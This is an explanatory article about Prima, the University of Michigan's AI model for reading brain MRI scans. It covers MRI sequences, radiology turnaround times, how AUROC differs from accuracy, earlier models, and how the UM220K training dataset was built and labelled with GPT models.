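# Prima, the University of Michigan's AI model for reading brain MRI scans

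## How brain MRI scans are read and how an AI reader is scored

Prima is an AI model that reads magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the brain. Todd Hollon, a neurosurgeon at the University of Michigan, built it with his Machine Learning in Neurosurgery Lab, using more than 220,000 past examinations from the university's health system. For each new examination, the model scores each of 52 diagnoses, including brain tumours and strokes, and ranks how urgently the patient needs attention. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the team's paper, *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data*, on 6 February 2026.

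### From the scanner to the report

A patient guide, *How to Read Your Brain MRI Radiology Report*, uses the example of a 64-year-old man whose headaches have worsened over three months. His examination, which radiologists call a study, consists of ten sequences. A sequence is a three-dimensional series of images taken with particular scanner settings. The settings differ between sequences and determine which tissues look bright and which look dark.

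All MRI scans rely on the same physics. The scanner's magnet lines up the protons in the body's water, a radio pulse knocks them out of line, and they give off radio energy as they settle back. Two timings largely determine how the image looks: the gap between one pulse and the next, and the delay before the scanner measures the returning signal. Case Western Reserve University's *Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI) of the Brain and Spine*, a teaching page, gives typical values. When both timings are short (about 500 and 14 milliseconds), the scanner produces a T1-weighted image, which shows anatomy well and on which the fluid around the brain is dark. When both are long (about 4,000 and 90 milliseconds), it produces a T2-weighted image, on which the fluid is bright. Much disease is also bright on T2 images, including swelling, tumours and patches where nerve fibres have lost their insulation.

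A bright lesion beside bright fluid is easy to miss on a T2 image. A FLAIR (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery) image looks similar, but normal fluid is dark while most lesions stay bright, so they are easier to see.

Diffusion images measure how freely water molecules move. When a stroke cuts off blood, the pumps in the cell walls fail and water shifts into the cells, where it has less room to move. The affected tissue then looks extremely bright. An example from Case Western Reserve University shows a fresh stroke that is obvious on the diffusion image but not visible on the FLAIR image of the same brain. For the contrast images, staff inject gadolinium, a metal compound that brightens blood vessels on T1 images. It also brightens places where the barrier between blood and brain has broken down, as happens in tumours, abscesses and inflammation. The man with headaches also had a gradient-echo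 sequence, which shows blood products as patches of lost signal, according to *MR Imaging in Neurocritical Care*.

A radiologist needs several of these at once. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* explains that the contrast image shows a brain tumour's active core, while the T2 image shows the surrounding swelling and the tumour tissue that does not take up contrast. Either image alone gives a misleading idea of the tumour's extent.

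The American College of Radiology's *ACR–ASNR–SPR Practice Parameter for the Performance and Interpretation of Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes a typical brain protocol as T1, T2, FLAIR and diffusion images, with contrast when the doctor suspects a leak in the blood-brain barrier. Each sequence is a stack of slices no more than 5 millimetres thick, with gaps of no more than 2.5 millimetres, and the set should cover the whole brain in more than one plane. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* (Mun, Wong and colleagues, 2021) cites a count in which the average MRI examination grew from 164 images in 1999 to 570 in 2010. The preprint of the Prima paper (Lyu, Harake and colleagues, 2025) puts the average Michigan study at over 1,000 images.

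Hospitals store scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the digital archive that replaced film. *Integrating AI into radiology workflow* describes how a technologist acquires the images, a router forwards them to the PACS, and radiologists open them there from dedicated workstations. According to Mun and colleagues, once a study is complete, the PACS adds it to a particular radiologist's worklist of studies waiting to be read, following the department's rules and each radiologist's specialty. A brain MRI would ideally go to a neuroradiologist, who specialises in the brain, spine and nerves.

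Many radiology departments read scans in the order they arrive, so urgent scans can wait behind routine ones. Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, timed eight radiologists at a Singapore hospital as they read 1,054 chest X-rays this way. Films with critical findings, such as a collapsed lung, took an average of 711 minutes from the start of the reporting session to the finished report. Normal films took 826 minutes, and films one step below critical took 926. The critical figure is rough because it comes from only 28 films, but the times show little sign that urgent films were read first, as expected when a queue ignores urgency. Software could instead score each study as it arrives and move the worrying ones up, which is one of the jobs Hollon's team has in mind for Prima.

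Those minutes are one version of turnaround time, a term with several meanings. *An Important and Often Ignored Turnaround Time in Radiology* divides the process into three stages: from the doctor's order to the finished scan, from the scan to an available report, and from then until the doctor reads it. Lyu and colleagues measure the second stage, which ends when the referring clinician can open the radiologist's report, and that is what the term usually means here. The Singapore figures count time only from when a radiologist started work, so they can't be compared directly with Michigan's.

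When the man's study reaches the top of the list, the neuroradiologist reads the reason for the examination, looks through the sequences, and compares them with earlier scans, in his case one from August 2018. Mun and colleagues note that radiologists make these comparisons by hand, which can be very time-consuming. The neuroradiologist then dictates the report. In this example, the findings section rules out a mass, a bleed or a stroke, records mild shrinkage of the brain within normal limits for his age, and mentions an 8-millimetre cyst of no clinical importance. The impression section gives the conclusions and any recommended next step. The radiologist signs the report and sends it to the doctor who ordered the scan.

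The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* defines the final, signed report as the definitive documentation of the examination. A preliminary report may come first when a patient needs immediate care, though it will probably be incomplete. When findings call for urgent treatment, the College recommends that the radiologist deliver them faster, and it considers a phone call or in-person conversation appropriate. But the radiologist can only call about a bleed after opening the study, so the timing of the call depends on the study's place in the worklist.

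### From a thousand images to 52 scores

Prima first turns a study into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises an image or a text, so that a computer can compare it with other studies. Prima's embedding of a study has 10,240 numbers. The individual numbers need not mean anything to a doctor. The distance between two lists matters because, if training has gone well, studies with similar findings get similar lists.

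Lyu and colleagues checked this with conditions including Dandy-Walker malformation, a rare defect in the development of the cerebellum. For each new study that showed the malformation, they retrieved the 20 studies from the older Michigan collection with the closest embeddings. On average, about four of the 20 also showed it. The rate in the whole collection was 335 in 221,147, or roughly one in 660.

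An embedding that groups patients this well can be used for more than one task. This is the idea behind a foundation model, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. After Prima's main training, the team kept the large network fixed and trained small networks on top of it, one for the diagnoses and others for urgency, referral to a specialist and the patient's age. Each small network takes Prima's summary of the images as its input, so it doesn't have to learn to interpret brain scans from scratch.

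Prima is also a vision-language model, which means that its developers trained it on images and text together. The term covers two kinds of system. The first turns an image and a text into separate embeddings and measures how close the two are. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. The second, which includes the 2023 model family LLaVA, takes in an image and a question and answers in words.

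For their comparisons, Lyu and colleagues gave CLIP-type models a slice of a scan and the sentence "A Brain MRI scan of a patient with [disease]", then measured how similar the two were. They gave LLaVA-type models a slice, asked whether it showed the disease, and calculated a score from the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer.

Prima is a matching model, trained on whole studies paired with summaries of their radiology reports. It does not write reports or converse. The university's announcement, Noah Fromson's *An AI model that can read and diagnose a brain MRI in seconds*, quotes Hollon's description of Prima as "ChatGPT for medical imaging", which may wrongly suggest that it converses. Lyu and colleagues list automated report writing and answering questions about images as future work.

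For the diagnoses, Prima outputs 52 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each condition. They need not add up to 1, because a patient can have a tumour and the swelling around it at the same time. For the man with headaches, the output could not include the size of his cyst, the comparison with 2018 or the remark that his brain looks normal for his age.

During training, the team gave extra weight to patients who had a condition, in proportion to its rarity, so that the network would not learn to ignore rare diseases. For Dandy-Walker malformation, which is very rare, the weight is about 660. If a network fitted such weighted data perfectly, a score of 0.5 would mean that the patient's risk was the same as the average patient's, not that the patient had a 50% chance of disease. Someone therefore has to decide how high a score must be to count as an alarm for each condition.

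### Sensitivity, specificity, accuracy and AUROC

With such a cut-off, every patient is either flagged or not, and the model can be scored on three measures. Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag. Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly.

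Accuracy is the most familiar of the three measures but the least informative for rare diseases. By the Michigan figures for Dandy-Walker malformation, a program that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99.85% of the studies, with perfect specificity but zero sensitivity.

The main measure in the Prima paper is a fourth one, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or often just AUC). It is calculated from the raw scores, without a cut-off. Suppose a model scores three patients who have a condition 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three who don't 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each patient who has the condition with each who doesn't gives nine pairs. The patients at 0.9 and 0.7 each outscore all three patients without the condition, which makes six correct pairs. The patient at 0.4 outscores two of them but not the one at 0.5, which adds two more. The model ranks eight of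 the nine pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, counting a tie as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The name refers to the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the share of patients without the condition who are wrongly flagged, as the cut-off moves from high to low. This area equals the share of pairs ranked correctly.

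The same six patients also show what the number leaves out. Here is what happens to them at four possible cut-offs.

| Flag scores above | Sick patients missed | Well patients flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% | 100% | 83% |
| 0.35 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 100% | 33% | 67% |

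The AUROC is 0.89 in every row. A hospital that used the first cut-off would miss two of the three sick patients, while one that used the last would miss none but raise two false alarms. AUROC doesn't set a cut-off, so a hospital can't use it to predict which of these results to expect. It also depends only on the ranking of the scores, not their size. Halving all six scores would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a cut-off of 0.5 would then flag nobody.

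The gap is wider for rare conditions. If a condition affects 15 patients in 10,000, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at its chosen cut-off would catch 13 or 14 of the 15. It would also flag about 1,000 people who do not have the condition, and a radiologist would have to review everyone flagged to find the few who do. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it compares one sick patient with one well patient, regardless of how many of each there are.

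A tool in actual use should therefore also be judged by its sensitivity and specificity. Sridharan and colleagues report these alongside AUROC for the chest X-ray software in Singapore, which ran with cut-offs fixed in advance. In an earlier check on 20,944 films, the AUROCs for the normal, non-urgent and urgent categories were 0.91 or 0.92. Sensitivity ranged from 82% to 93% across the urgency levels, and specificity from 91% to 99%. Although the AUROCs were almost identical, software with a sensitivity of 82% misses 18 of every 100 patients who belong in a category, compared with seven at 93%.

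Researchers often print AUROC as a percentage, which makes it easy to mistake for accuracy. In the table above, no cut-off gives an accuracy of 89%. Prima's main result is a mean AUROC of 92.0% across the 52 diagnoses. On average, Prima gave a patient with a given condition a higher score than a patient without it about 92 times in 100. The university's announcement instead highlighted "up to 97.5% accuracy".

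## Rising MRI demand and the narrow AI tools available before 2023

Hospitals and clinics worldwide perform about 100 million MRI studies a year, according to Lyu and colleagues, and 20% to 30% of them concern neurological disease. In the University of Michigan's archive, the number of brain MRIs has doubled about every six years for two decades, a roughly tenfold increase. Some of that growth may reflect the health system taking on more patients or hospitals, so it doesn't measure national demand. The number of studies also understates the increase in work, because a typical study now contains far more images than it did in the 1990s.

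### Longer waits in Michigan

The mean turnaround time at Michigan rose from about 18 hours in 2012 to over 54 hours in 2024. Measuring from 2012 gives the largest possible increase because that year was the low point. The steady year-on-year rise began only in 2019.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the longer waits to the growing number of scans. Both rose together after 2019, but the number of scans had already been growing for more than a decade, so volume alone doesn't fully explain the waits. Perhaps the department could handle the growth for years and then reached capacity.

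The mean also doesn't show how unevenly waiting times are distributed. If nine patients get their reports in half a day and a tenth waits 18 days, the mean is 2.25 days, although no patient's wait was close to that. The tenth patient accounts for 18 of the 22.5 days of waiting. Michigan's actual waiting times are also skewed. Studies that took more than two days account for most of the total patient-days of waiting.

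These times end at the final report, so a patient still counts as waiting even if a radiologist phoned the ward about a bleed within the hour. The figures are therefore a better guide to the department's backlog than to how long doctors waited for urgent findings.

The team used odds ratios to see which groups of patients waited longest. Patients from sparsely populated rural areas had 2 to 5 times the odds of a seven-day turnaround, compared with patients from urban areas. The odds of an event are the number of people it happens to divided by the number it doesn't happen to, so if 10 of 100 patients wait a week, the odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

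Lyu and colleagues describe this as "2 to 5 times more likely", which is nearly right if such waits are rare but misleading if they are common. If 1% of urban patients wait a week, an odds ratio of 5 means 4.8% of rural patients do, almost five times the urban rate. If 10% of urban patients wait a week, the same odds ratio means 36% of rural patients do, less than four times the urban rate.

The comparison is good evidence that rural patients waited longer, but it doesn't show why. Long drives to the scanner can't explain the gap, because the measured wait begins after the scan. The team used Fisher's exact test, which compares two groups on one outcome and doesn't adjust for other differences between them. If the urban group included more emergency patients, whose scans hospitals tend to prioritize, that alone could produce a gap.

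Weekend scans were slower too, with about twice the odds of a long wait. The paper defines a long wait as "three or more days" in the main text but "exceeding 2 days" in the figure caption. These definitions agree only if the team counted in whole days. The difference matters particularly for weekend scans, because the lower threshold would include many that had simply waited for Monday. For example, a scan taken on Saturday morning and read by a radiologist on Monday afternoon has waited more than two days but less than three.

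The team later used the same groups of patients to check whether Prima itself missed more diagnoses in some of them than in others.

### National waits and the supply of radiologists

The best US figures on waits for scan interpretation come from the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, the American College of Radiology's research institute. It analysed 2.58 million outpatient scans of all kinds from a 5% sample of claims to Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. HealthDay's *2014 to 2023 saw increase in imaging turnaround time* gives the mean wait as 0.091 days in 2014 and 0.193 days in 2023. Radiology Business' *Imaging interpretation turnaround times more than double over a decade* converts these to about 2 hours 11 minutes and 4 hours 37 minutes, which suggests more precision than the data have. Medicare claims record dates but not times, so the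 averages most likely combine many same-day readings, counted as zero, with a minority that took a day or more.

In August 2026 the institute extended the series by a year. Waits rose another 27% in 2024, to 177% above their 2014 level, according to the trade magazine ITN (2026). They had been largely flat until 2021, and 92% of the increase came from 2022 to 2024. MRI waits rose 278% from 2014 to 2024, but only 4.5% in the last year of that period. Christoph Wald, a radiologist and co-author, said that practices may have begun to prioritize MRI and CT, but that nobody knows why the types of scan differ.

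By these numbers, the national mean wait in 2024 was about six hours, against 54 in Michigan. Part of the difference arises because the national figure includes X-rays and ultrasound and counts a same-day reading as no wait. A university hospital also receives more of the difficult cases. Even so, Michigan's waits look unusually long, and 2.25 days should not be taken as the normal wait for an American brain scan. The social pattern seems to be national. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that waits in the Medicare data were consistently longer in lower-income communities and that the gap has widened.

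AuntMinnie's *Imaging exam interpretation times show sharp increase* quotes the researchers' view that the "radiology workforce has reached maximum capacity". They cite earlier work linking late reports to longer hospital stays. It is still unknown whether these particular delays harmed anyone. AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024* reports that the researchers want future studies to examine the effect on patients, among other questions.

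In its forecast of the shortage, the institute counted 37,482 radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients in 2023, according to HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055*. It expects that number to grow by 25.7% to 47,119 in 2055 if the number of training posts stays the same, or by 40.3% to 52,591 if posts increase. Over the same period, it expects imaging use to grow by 17% to 27%, depending on the type of scan, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction*.

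These studies project that today's radiologist shortage, which headlines said would last until 2055, would stay roughly the same size even without new training posts, because supply would grow about as fast as demand. With new posts, supply would grow faster. The shortage could still worsen, mainly because radiologists have been leaving the profession sooner since the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the abstract of *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* (2025), this would leave 3,116 fewer radiologists in 2055 than the earlier rate of departures would.

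Some radiologists don't believe the forecasts. Ned Holman, who practises in Alaska, objected that nobody can know how technology or law will affect the profession over 30 years, and Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055* describes similar doubts from others. The College also has a stake in the projections. It had asked Congress to favour radiology when funding new training posts only days before its journal published them. Neither point much weakens the turnaround figures, which come from past claims rather than forecasts.

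AI is only one possible remedy. In a 2024 article that the Prima paper cites on imaging demand, Elizabeth Rula, the institute's director, said AI or non-physician staff might help but put more weight on ordering fewer unnecessary scans. She urged policymakers to follow through on the Protecting Access to Medicare Act, a 2014 law meant to make doctors check that an advanced scan is appropriate before ordering it. Fewer scans or more radiologists would shorten the queue. Software that reorders the queue changes who waits, but it adds capacity only if it also makes radiologists faster.

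### Models for one sequence and one question

Most earlier AI models for brain MRI took one sequence, hand-picked by the developers, and answered one question about it. Lyu and colleagues give the examples of FLAIR images for finding lesions and T1 images for predicting dementia. Hospitals use different protocols, and even within one hospital a study of the pituitary gland contains different sequences from a study for epilepsy. Developers therefore chose a single common sequence to get uniform input, but this discarded most of each study and excluded every patient who lacked that sequence.

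In a typical and fairly ambitious example, *A Deep Learning-based Model for Detecting Abnormalities on Brain MR Images* (Gauriau, Bizzo and colleagues, 2021) described a convolutional neural network, which detects patterns by passing small filters over an image. The network was trained to sort FLAIR images into "likely normal" and "likely abnormal". The images came from two continents and covered bleeds, strokes, tumours and other conditions. One version, trained on images from one institution's dataset of 2,839 patients, had an AUROC of 0.78 on patients from another institution, measured against the original radiology reports.

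The team deserves credit for testing at a different institution, since models often perform worse outside the one where they were developed. Its result of 0.78 is therefore probably more realistic than many of the higher figures from that period. Hollon's team later used 0.78 as the benchmark when calculating how many patients its own test needed.

The model could not identify what was wrong, which limits its use for triage. About 60% of the Michigan training studies contain a significant abnormality, so even a model that perfectly separated normal from abnormal scans would move more than half of those studies to the front of the queue. Using FLAIR was another limitation, since a very recent stroke may not show on it.

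*Automated detection of critical findings in multi-parametric brain MRI*, also from 2021, describes a system of networks that combined several MRI sequences rather than using just one. The system was designed to detect critical findings, but patients with slow-growing tumours or malformations also need a diagnosis.

### Learning from reports

The need for labelled scans made it hard to widen the range of diagnoses. Training a network in the usual way requires a specialist to mark each brain MRI with the correct answer, and specialists are expensive and have a backlog. The list of answers is also fixed in advance. If a hospital has a model for detecting tumours and later wants one for a particular type, a radiologist has to label the scans again.

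In *A self-supervised text-vision framework for automated brain abnormality detection* (2024), Wood, Guilhem and colleagues avoided this problem by using reports radiologists had already written. Their preprint appeared in May 2024, in the last month of Prima's one-year test, so it is better seen as a parallel effort than a forerunner. The team collected 81,936 adult examinations from two London hospital trusts and used 50,523 of the reports for training.

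The team first trained a language model, NeuroBERT, to turn a report into an embedding of 768 numbers. The standard version of BERT, a widely used general-purpose language model from Google, was a poor fit for the reports' vocabulary. It splits "haemorrhage", for example, into five meaningless pieces ("ha", "em", "or", "rh" and "age"). So the team built a vocabulary of 10,000 entries from the reports. NeuroBERT then learned to fill in hidden words, and after that to recognise whether a findings section and a summary came from the same report. The second task made it give more weight to what the radiologist had thought important, since a summary leaves out the rest.

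The team then trained a separate convolutional network for each of eight common types of MRI sequence. Each network was trained to convert a scan into the same 768 numbers that NeuroBERT had produced from the matching report. A user could then type a sentence such as "there is an acute stroke" and measure how closely a new scan matched it, even though no one had labelled any strokes for training.

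For the main test, three neuroradiologists labelled 800 examinations as normal or abnormal. The network for T2 images performed best, with an AUROC of 0.925, and the network for one of the contrast sequences performed worst, with 0.769. Using the highest abnormality score from any sequence in an examination raised the AUROC to 0.950. The team also tested five diagnoses, each on 100 patients with the condition and 100 without it. The AUROC was 0.943 for acute stroke and 0.935 for multiple sclerosis, but 0.810 for hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain.

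The model performed less well at other hospitals. The journal version, *Self-supervised text-vision alignment for automated brain MRI abnormality detection* (Wood, Guilhem and colleagues, 2025), added 1,369 examinations from four other English hospitals. The AUROC for normal against abnormal ranged from 0.85 in Yeovil to 0.90 in Bedford, compared with 0.95 where the model was developed. These results are still good and clearly above the other team's 0.78, though the two teams tested on different patients, so a strict comparison isn't possible. A randomised trial across the UK was due to start in 2026, according to King's College London's *AI brain scan model identifies stroke, brain tumours and aneurysms* (2025).

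Each network processed one sequence, and the system kept only the highest score. This works when an abnormality is clear on at least one sequence, such as a small metastasis visible only after contrast, but the system can't combine clues from several sequences, as a radiologist does when judging the extent of a tumour. More data would not have fixed this weakness. The London team had also tested only five named diagnoses, and only in adults. No direct comparison with Prima exists, because the London model had no public version and Lyu and colleagues left it out of their tests.

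### Training on a whole health system's records

The other idea behind Prima came from a text-only project. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes NYUTron, a language model trained on 7.25 million clinical notes from 387,144 patients at four NYU Langone Health hospitals in New York. Earlier projects had tended to assemble a dataset for each question. The NYUTron team instead used every department's notes as they were and trained the model to fill in hidden words.

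They then gave it labelled examples for five tasks, including predicting whether a patient would die in hospital, return within 30 days or have an insurance claim refused. Its AUROC ranged from 0.787 to 0.949, which was 5 to 15 percentage points better than conventional models using structured data such as age and heart rate.

For a project like Prima, the more important result was that NYUTron's first stage of training, on ordinary hospital records, reduced the number of labels it needed. NYUTron needed 10,000 labelled examples to reach an AUROC of about 0.75 on predicting readmission, while the same network without that stage needed 100,000. If hospital records can replace nine-tenths of the labels, a hospital with a large archive already has most of what it needs to build such a model.

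Jiang and colleagues also showed that the choice of test patients affects a model's measured performance. The AUROC for predicting readmission was 0.841 on notes picked at random from the same years as the training data, but 0.802 on notes from a later period. The lower figure is the relevant one because a hospital can only use a model on future patients. Hollon's team likewise tested Prima on patients who came after its training data ended.

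Even for reading text, NYUTron needed a separate model and labelled dataset for each task, as Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*. Its only information about a brain scan was what a radiologist had already written, so it could not help with scans still waiting to be read.

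## Assembling 221,147 hospital studies for training, 2023

Hollon's team had scans as well as reports because Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, has stored its images digitally for more than two decades. In 2023 the team turned that archive into UM220K, the dataset it used to train Prima.

### Searching and filtering the archive

Lyu and colleagues searched the database of Michigan Medicine's PACS for every MRI completed by 30 May 2023 that covered the head, brain, eye sockets, face or neck. The search returned 279,908 hits.

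The team then removed 56,502 search results that had no radiology report, another 1,744 that had fewer than two usable sequences, and 515 more that had corrupted data. That left 221,147 studies from over 170,000 patients, with 5.6 million sequences and 362 million slices.

The paper describes UM220K as including all patients whom the health system treated or received by referral since radiology went digital. The search covered all of them, but the resulting dataset is not quite complete because a fifth of the hits had no report. This loss does little harm if the missing reports were scattered at random, but it would matter more if they were concentrated in one group, such as patients who brought their scans from another hospital.

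An average study in UM220K has about 25 sequences and 1,600 slices, compared with ten sequences for the man with headaches. Part of the difference probably comes from images that the scanner's software computes from other images. One sequence name in the paper, "_plus_COR_MPR", appears to describe existing images resliced in another plane. The 5.6 million sequences were therefore not all acquired separately.

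The team did little other filtering and kept specialised protocols, such as those for the pituitary and epilepsy. It standardised the images by turning them all to the same orientation, resizing each slice to 256 by 256 pixels and making the slices at least 4 millimetres thick. The last step removes fine detail from sequences with much thinner slices, which could matter for very small lesions, but ordinary brain sequences lose little because their slices are often about that thick already.

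### The patients and the 52 diagnoses

The patients include children and adults, most of them Michigan residents. The busiest imaging centres are in populous counties and higher-income counties, so rural patients, who tended to wait longest for their reports, probably contribute fewer studies. The dataset is also weighted towards recent years. If the archive doubled every six years, slightly more than half of its studies date from the last six.

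About 40% of the studies, or some 88,000, show no significant abnormality. The share of abnormal scans is probably higher than at a community hospital. This helps a model learn rare diseases, but it also makes the training data less representative of patients elsewhere.

The team chose 52 diagnoses to cover the main neurological disorders, including adult and childhood tumours, strokes, bleeds, infections, inflammatory diseases such as multiple sclerosis, malformations, cysts and injuries.

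Three of the 52 labels mark traces of treatment rather than diseases: a craniotomy (a surgical opening in the skull), a cavity where a surgeon has removed tissue, and a catheter that drains fluid. Others, such as swelling or a shift of the brain's midline, are effects that many diseases can cause. Some labels also overlap. Glioma, a family of brain tumours, has its own label, and so do high-grade, low-grade and brainstem gliomas. A patient with a large tumour that has been operated on could easily have six or seven positive labels, so 52 somewhat overstates how many separate diseases Prima covers.

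The list of 52 labels also covers less than the search did. It has no label specific to the face or the eye socket, so a scan could show serious disease there and still count as negative for every label.

### Condensing the reports with GPT-3.5

Prima's main training rewarded it for matching each scan to its own report among many others. Full reports make this too easy, because a model could use details other than the findings to make the match. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a 73-year-old man whose lung cancer had spread to his brain. Besides the findings, his report records the strength of the scanner's magnet, the brand and dose of the contrast agent, and the sequences acquired.

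A network could learn to recognise the scanner and protocol from the images, find the report that mentions them, and score well without learning what a tumour looks like. Radiologists' wording habits offer similar shortcuts. The result is overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training data that do not help with new patients.

The team therefore had GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, condense each report in stages. For the man with lung cancer, the first stage produced a list of six items. The second removed the normal findings, including the absence of a fresh bleed, leaving four. The third removed sizes and comparisons with earlier scans, so a "stable" metastasis became a metastasis. Removing the comparisons makes sense because Prima processes one study at a time, and a single study cannot show whether a tumour has grown.

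The final list contained the metastasis, shrinkage of the brain, long-standing damage from diseased small vessels, and cysts in the sinuses. Despite instructions to drop normal findings, GPT-3.5 kept the shrinkage, which the radiologist had called appropriate for the man's age. It also gave the harmless sinus cysts their own entry, just like the metastasis.

To measure the benefit, the team trained another version of Prima on the full reports. Its mean AUROC across the 52 diagnoses was 87.5%, compared with 90.1% for the standard version working from images alone. The standard version ranked about a fifth fewer pairs wrongly, which is a useful gain, but the model trained on full reports still performed fairly well. In the first preprint, from February 2025, Lyu and colleagues wrote that this model suffered "heavily" from overfitting. The December 2025 revision omits "heavily", and its wording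 fits the results better.

The team also compared GPT-3.5's summaries with an expert's on 100 studies from the test year. Prima picked the correct scan for 55% of GPT-3.5's summaries and 53% of the expert's, and it picked the correct summary for 55% of the scans with either set. None of the differences was statistically significant, though a comparison of only 100 studies could have missed a difference of several points. The comparison measured how well the summaries worked for matching, not whether they were correct, so GPT-3.5 could have left out an important finding in some reports without much effect on these figures.

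### Labelling with keywords and GPT-4

The summaries were enough for the main training, but the small network that produces the 52 scores needed a definite yes or no for every diagnosis in every study. That comes to about 11.5 million answers, too many to write by hand.

The team first searched the reports for keywords. For a subdural haematoma, a pool of blood between the brain and the skull, it selected reports that contained both "subdural" and "hemat". It then gave GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, each selected report with the keywords and the name of the diagnosis, and asked for a yes-or-no answer.

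Keywords alone would have produced many false labels, because radiologists often name a condition to rule it out. The report on the man with lung cancer mentions bleeding, hydrocephalus and a Chiari malformation (in which the lowest part of the brain sits too far down), none of which he had. The researchers used GPT-4 to distinguish such mentions from real diagnoses.

The team checked the labels against those of one expert, co-author Anna-Katharina Meissner of the University of Cologne, using 100 reports for each of five diagnoses.

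| Diagnosis | Expert said yes | Of these, GPT-4 said no | Expert said no | Of these, GPT-4 said yes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic stroke | 48 | 1 | 52 | 5 | 94% |
| Brain abscess | 32 | 2 | 68 | 2 | 96% |
| Arachnoid cyst | 73 | 7 | 27 | 0 | 93% |
| Meningioma | 84 | 5 | 16 | 2 | 93% |
| Chiari malformation | 23 | 0 | 77 | 6 | 94% |

The paper reports a mean agreement of 94.0 ± 1.1%. The 1.1 is the spread across the five diagnoses, not the uncertainty in the average. With 30 disagreements in 500 reports, the true agreement rate for these five diagnoses could plausibly be from about 92% to 96%.

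Lyu and colleagues call this comparable to expert human annotators. It may well be, but they compared GPT-4 with only one expert, so the check does not show how often two experts would agree.

Error rates for some conditions were higher than the average. GPT-4 found a Chiari malformation in 29 reports, and the expert rejected six of them, about a fifth. It also missed seven of 73 arachnoid cysts, which are fluid-filled sacs in the brain's lining. False positives are especially damaging for rare conditions. If a fifth of the positive labels for Dandy-Walker malformation were also wrong, about 70 of its 335 cases would be false.

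### What the check left out

The other 47 labels had no such check. The team chose the five to represent different kinds of disease, which makes them more informative than five similar tumours would have been. But all five are fairly definite diagnoses with standard names. Reports are probably harder to classify as yes or no for vaguer labels, such as mass effect (pressure on nearby tissue) or brain shrinkage, because radiologists describe these in many different words and degrees of severity.

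The check also gives little information about cases that the keywords missed. Meissner found a meningioma, a tumour of the brain's lining, in 84 of the 100 reports for that diagnosis, far more than a random sample of any hospital's scans would contain. The team must have chosen reports likely to mention the condition, perhaps those that had already passed the keyword filter. The 94% therefore mainly measures how well GPT-4 read the reports it received.

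The filter could miss cases. A report of "subdural hemorrhage" contains "subdural" but not "hemat". The report on the man with lung cancer describes his small vessel disease, another of the 52 labels, as "chronic microvascular ischemia", so a search for "small vessel" would have missed it. A good list of synonyms would catch many such reports, but any that remained would have been labeled negative without being sent to GPT-4. To estimate how many there were, someone would have to read a random sample of the reports the filter rejected.

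Labels can also be wrong because of mistakes in the original reports. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier studies that put the diagnostic accuracy of expert neuroradiologists at over 94%, which still allows for errors in several reports per hundred. If a radiologist overlooked a small aneurysm, GPT-4 and the expert would both correctly find no mention of one in the report, but the label would still be wrong.

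Radiologists also hedge in their reports. A report may say that a mass is probably a high-grade glioma but could be a metastasis, and only a biopsy can confirm which it is. GPT-4 still had to turn such reports into yes-or-no labels. The labels therefore record GPT-4's interpretation of what radiologists thought at the time. The team used them to train and score the diagnosis network, so errors in the labels also affect the reported performance.

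### UM220K and the Scottish collection

A Scottish collection has almost twice as many MRI studies as UM220K, which both preprints call "the largest MRI dataset". *A large dataset of brain imaging linked to health systems data* (Camilleri, Gouzou and colleagues, 2026) describes 417,341 head MRI studies from Scotland's National Health Service, along with about 846,000 CT studies.

| | UM220K | Scottish collection (MRI only) |
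|---|---|---|
| Studies | 221,147 | 417,341 |
| Patients | Over 170,000 | About 300,000 |
| Sequences | 5.6 million | 3.37 million |
| Slices | 362 million | 130.3 million |
| Period | Two decades, to May 2023 | 2010 to 2018 |
| Ages | Children and adults | Adults |
| Radiology reports | With every study | Missing for many studies |

UM220K has more images than the Scottish dataset. Its average study has about three times as many sequences and five times as many slices. The extra images are an advantage for training a network, although more slices of one patient's brain add less variety than images from a new patient would.

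The Michigan count includes only studies that passed the filters, while the Scottish count covers the raw collection. About 30% of the Scottish study folders, CT and MRI together, had no report in the expected format. If the share were the same for MRI alone, about 290,000 studies would remain, still more than Michigan's 221,147.

The Scottish scans, however, are much less ready for training. Their labels are messy, with 56,624 different descriptions for the MRI sequences. For a project on predicting dementia, Camilleri and colleagues wanted only whole-brain T1, T2 and FLAIR images taken without contrast, and wrote rules to find them. They received 21,197 MRI studies and found usable sequences in 15,558. Hollon's team avoided most of this sorting because it designed Prima to accept any sequence.

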